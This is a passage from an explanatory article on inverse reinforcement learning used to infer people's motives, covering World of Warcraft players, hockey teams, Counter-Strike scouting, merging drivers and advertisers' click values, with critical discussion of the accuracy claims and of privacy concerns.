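These differences agree with earlier studies of the game, but some of them may reflect players' opportunities rather than their preferences. The higher-level group includes avatars that have no levels left to gain. Players without a guild earn no relationship reward by definition, whether they prefer to play alone or have not found a guild that will accept them.

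### How well the weights predict moves

Wang and colleagues checked the weights by predicting each player's next move in the dataset. Players had between a few and over a hundred zones to choose from, depending on their level.

| Prediction based on | Correct moves |
|---|---|
| Inferred weights | 56.5% |
| Inferred weights with small random errors | 52.5% |
| Large-margin Q-learning, an older inverse method | 47.2% |
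| Advancement alone | 45.9% |
| Copying recorded moves | 31.0% |
| Inferred weights, with a linear model instead of the network | 29.5% |

The large lead over the copying program is weak evidence for the inferred rewards. Without the neural network, the same method does slightly worse than copying, so the lead may come mostly from the network. The comparison with advancement alone is fairer because both predictions use the network, and the other four motivations add about 11 percentage points. A program that always predicted "stay" would also have been a useful comparison, since many players are probably still in the same zone ten minutes later.

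Wang, Sun and Zheng (2019) relaxed the assumption about the players in a second version of the paper, under the same main title. They count a player's behaviour as reasonable unless some alternative would have been better for every motivation at once. By a theorem they cite, this means the behaviour is the best possible for some set of weights on the motivations, which can differ between players.

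The new method's accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 48.6% to 59.2% for three older inverse methods. A prediction now counted as correct if the player made the move at any time in the next five steps, so this figure can't be compared with the earlier 56.5%. The paper also reports a smaller error in estimating how much value players collect, 11.0% to 13.2% instead of about 20%. This calculation treats each method's own weights as correct, so it doesn't test whether the weights match what players want.

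Wang and colleagues warn that badly defining one of the five rewards harms the newer method more than the older ones. They also acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish intent from poor play using inverse methods. For example, a player who spends hundreds of hours on solo quests and barely gains a level may love those quests or may not know a faster way to level up.

### From motives to ratings

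Later studies applied similar ideas to rating players. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Team Sports* (Luo, Schulte and Poupart, 2020) analysed 4.5 million events from 1,202 professional ice hockey games. It modelled the home team and the away team as two players, and inferred each one's reward by treating the other's estimated policy as part of the environment. Hockey records are detailed enough to estimate the game's dynamics by counting how often each action led from one situation to another.

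The ordinary inverse method failed to recover the importance of goals, mainly because goals are so rare. Luo and colleagues added a term that pulls the inferred reward towards 1 for a goal and 0 for anything else. The corrected reward predicted recorded play better than either the ordinary inferred reward or a reward for goals alone. They could do this only because everybody knows that hockey teams want to score. If a World of Warcraft player's main goal were equally rare, such as finding one particular item, the ordinary method could miss it without anyone noticing.

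In *Scouting By Reward*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to help esports clubs find players who resemble a star. They trained a separate model for each of five professionals in the shooter Counter-Strike 2, using a discriminator that learns to tell the professional's moves from a program's imitations. On 50 unseen clips, the models picked the right professional 84% of the time, while four analysts from a professional club averaged 57%. The analysts' similarity scores for the clips correlated more strongly with the reference ranking (0.49) than the models' scores did (0.39).

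The discriminator's score, which Yan and colleagues call a reward, measures how closely someone's play resembles the star's. A beginner who wants the same things as the star would still score badly for lack of skill. Some weapon and glove designs were also visible in the clips, which may have revealed who was playing.

Game designers can also use inferred rewards to build computer-controlled players that behave like people. Cilan and Özgövde note in their review that such players are more believable but hard to control once the program has learned the reward. Players built with hand-set rewards are easier to control but less believable, because those rewards need not match how any real person plays.

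### Asking the players

Unlike these studies, *Your Gameplay Says It All* (Melhart, Azadvar and colleagues, 2019) asked players what they wanted. The study collected play records and questionnaires from 443 players of Tom Clancy's The Division, an online shooter in which players team up for missions and can also attack each other. It kept 298 players after removing faulty and extreme records. The 24 questions covered competence, autonomy, relatedness (feeling connected to others) and presence (feeling immersed in the game).

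A program then compared players two at a time and used 30 features of their play, such as hours spent in groups, to predict which of them had reported the higher score. It was right about 80% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's headline figures of 92% to 94% come from the best of ten test groups. Each group had about 30 people, and the program compared roughly 270 pairs of them on a typical question, so its accuracy on one group could easily be unusually high by chance.

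The program learns which habits go with which answers. It doesn't learn a reward function, so it can't predict play under new rules. It may also be partly detecting enthusiasm, since players with high predicted scores for competence and autonomy had generally played more and completed more missions.

A survey could test part of what Wang and colleagues inferred. If players with a high weight on relationship also named friendship as a reason for playing, that would support the ranking of players by how much they value relationship. It would not confirm that relationship matters half as much as advancement, because an answer such as "strongly agree" does not measure how many levels a player would give up for an evening with the guild. The survey would also need to ask what players want. The Division questionnaire measures their experience of the game, and a lonely player may report little connection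 to others while wanting it badly.

People can also be wrong about their own motives, or prefer not to admit them. When the survey and the inferred reward disagree, a researcher can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong.

### Merging traffic

Drivers have fewer plausible motives than players of an online game, so their reward is easier to specify. Tian and colleagues applied their method, which assumes that drivers reason only a few steps ahead, to recordings of cars forced to merge into another lane. They used 30 encounters to infer how much drivers in each lane value progress, comfort and safety, and tested the results on 15 others.

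| Assumption about drivers | Correct predictions of who yields | Average distance from the real path |
|---|---|---|
| Different depths of reasoning | 93% | 10.86 |
| Everyone reasons one step ahead | 73% | 17.38 |
| One leads and the other follows | 60% | 24.02 |

There were so few test encounters that the gap between 93% and 73% is a difference of about three encounters. The method with different depths also had the advantage of being able to choose the depth that suited each encounter.

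The three methods gave different estimates of the drivers' preferences from the same recordings. Under the method that lets drivers reason to different depths, the merging driver balanced safety, progress and comfort, while the driver with the right of way cared mostly about progress and comfort. Under the method that assumes everyone reasons one step ahead, both drivers favoured safety and comfort. The leader-follower method gave two answers for the driver with the right of way, depending on the random starting point.

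Tian and colleagues find their result intuitive because drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to others. But a driver who cares a great deal about safety and expects the other driver to brake would behave in much the same way, and the recordings contain no direct evidence of what the driver expected.

Some traffic researchers avoid modelling expectations by treating other cars as moving obstacles. Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2021), in *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, tested this shortcut in simulations with known rewards, not on traffic records. It worked fairly well when two vehicles crossed paths. The true weight on keeping apart was −8 for both vehicles. The shortcut estimated it at −6.1 and −6.3, and their own method, which infers both vehicles' rewards together, estimated it at −7.1 and −7.3.

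The shortcut failed when one player wanted to influence the other. In another simulation, player 2 liked to be near player 1, and player 1 earned a reward when player 2 was at a certain spot, so player 1 went there and player 2 followed. The true weight on player 1's reward was 25. The joint method recovered 23.9, but the shortcut could not detect the reward because it treated player 2's path as fixed. A driver who edges forward to make another car brake would cause the same problem in real records. The joint method is limited by its use of quadratic curves to approximate all rewards. When player 2's attraction followed a bell curve instead, the joint method's estimate rose to 34.3.

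### What a click is worth to an advertiser

Online advertising auctions avoid two of the usual difficulties, because the auctioneer knows the rules exactly and can use its logs to work out what a different bid would have won. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) used data from Microsoft's search advertising auctions to infer how much a click was worth to each bidder. They assumed only that each bidder had learned to bid nearly as well as the best fixed bid in hindsight, not that the bidders were in equilibrium.

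Suppose a fixed bid $b'$ would have brought an advertiser $\Delta P(b')$ more clicks than its actual bids did, at an extra cost of $\Delta C(b')$. If the advertiser values a click at $v$ and missed out on at most $\epsilon$ in profit, then

$$v\,\Delta P(b') - \Delta C(b') \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } b'.$$

For example, a higher bid might have won 100 more clicks for an extra \$150, and a lower one might have lost 100 clicks and saved \$80. If the advertiser missed no profit, a click is worth between \$0.80 and \$1.50. If it may have missed up to \$20, the range widens to \$0.60 to \$1.70.

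The records contain the bids but not what the advertiser earned from each click, so the auctioneer cannot check the inferred value directly. The calculation also holds the other bids fixed, although rivals might have changed theirs if the advertiser had bid differently.

### Who stays, who leaves and who plays together

Watching the same person with different partners helps to separate concern for others from private tastes, but players of live games usually choose whom they play with. Bell, Sheth and Kaiser, in *A Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of User Profiles in World of Warcraft*, observe that players often form communities with similar interests or styles of play. A helpful player in a guild of helpful people may never meet a partner who gives nothing back, so the records may not show whether the player's help depends on getting something in return. A change in behaviour after a player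 switches guilds is also hard to interpret, because the player may have moved after losing interest in what the old guild did.

Strangers mix more thoroughly on roads, but each driver usually appears in a traffic recording only once. Researchers therefore infer one shared reward for all drivers in the same position, as Tian and colleagues did for each lane.

People who don't enjoy a game also tend to stop playing it. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 40% of players leave within a year of their first visit. Departures can change the average weights even if nobody's preferences change. If half of the players put a weight of 0.1 on teamwork and half put 0.3, the average is 0.2. If half of the first group then leaves, the average rises to 0.23. Wang and colleagues found that teamwork and relationship gained weight over the three years and suggest that players were becoming more involved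 in the game. The same trend could appear if players who cared less about these rewards were more likely to leave.

One person can also have several avatars. Huang and Sun point out that most online games let a player create more than one character. When an avatar disappears, its player may have switched to another, and the method would treat the two avatars as separate players with separate motives.

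### When the game changes

In November 2008, the Wrath of the Lich King expansion raised the maximum level in World of Warcraft from 70 to 80. Wang and colleagues found that the weights on advancement and competition rose sharply at about that time. They attribute the first change to players rushing through the ten new levels and starting new characters, and the second to players practising with those characters against other people. (They describe the shaman as one of two new classes, but a sample record that Lee and colleagues print from January 2006 already contains one.)

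Players at level 70 may have wanted to advance all along but had no way to do it, in which case the expansion changed their opportunities rather than their preferences. The weight on teamwork fell whenever the weight on advancement rose, but this is also hard to interpret because all five weights must add up to 1.

Wang and colleagues could have used the expansion to test the inferred rewards. They could have inferred the weights from play before November 2008, then combined them with the new rules to predict where players would go afterwards. Instead, they inferred new weights for each period, which describes the change but does not show whether the old weights could have predicted it.

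### Inferring motives without asking

Game companies can apply these methods to people who never agreed to a study. In *How Data Science and Machine Learning can help create better games*, Massive Entertainment, the studio behind The Division, reports that it can now infer motivation for all the millions of people who play its games. It trained the program on data from fewer than 300 volunteers, who may differ from players who ignore surveys. The studio has no survey answers from those players to check its inferences against.

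Outsiders can also collect much of the data. Any World of Warcraft player could have run the query that Lee and colleagues used, and Bell and colleagues gathered complete histories of about six million characters from public pages. Lee and colleagues replaced the names of avatars and guilds with random numbers, but each name always received the same number, so the histories stayed intact, including the times of play. Huang and Sun developed an algorithm that uses patterns in playing times to group avatars by owner, since one player's avatars cannot be active at the same time.

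The inferences have commercial value. Lee and colleagues describe a model, built on the same records, that predicted two months ahead, with over 80% accuracy, whether committed players would let their subscriptions lapse. Wang and colleagues' method can produce weights for a single player, including one for escapism, from little more than login times and avatar locations.
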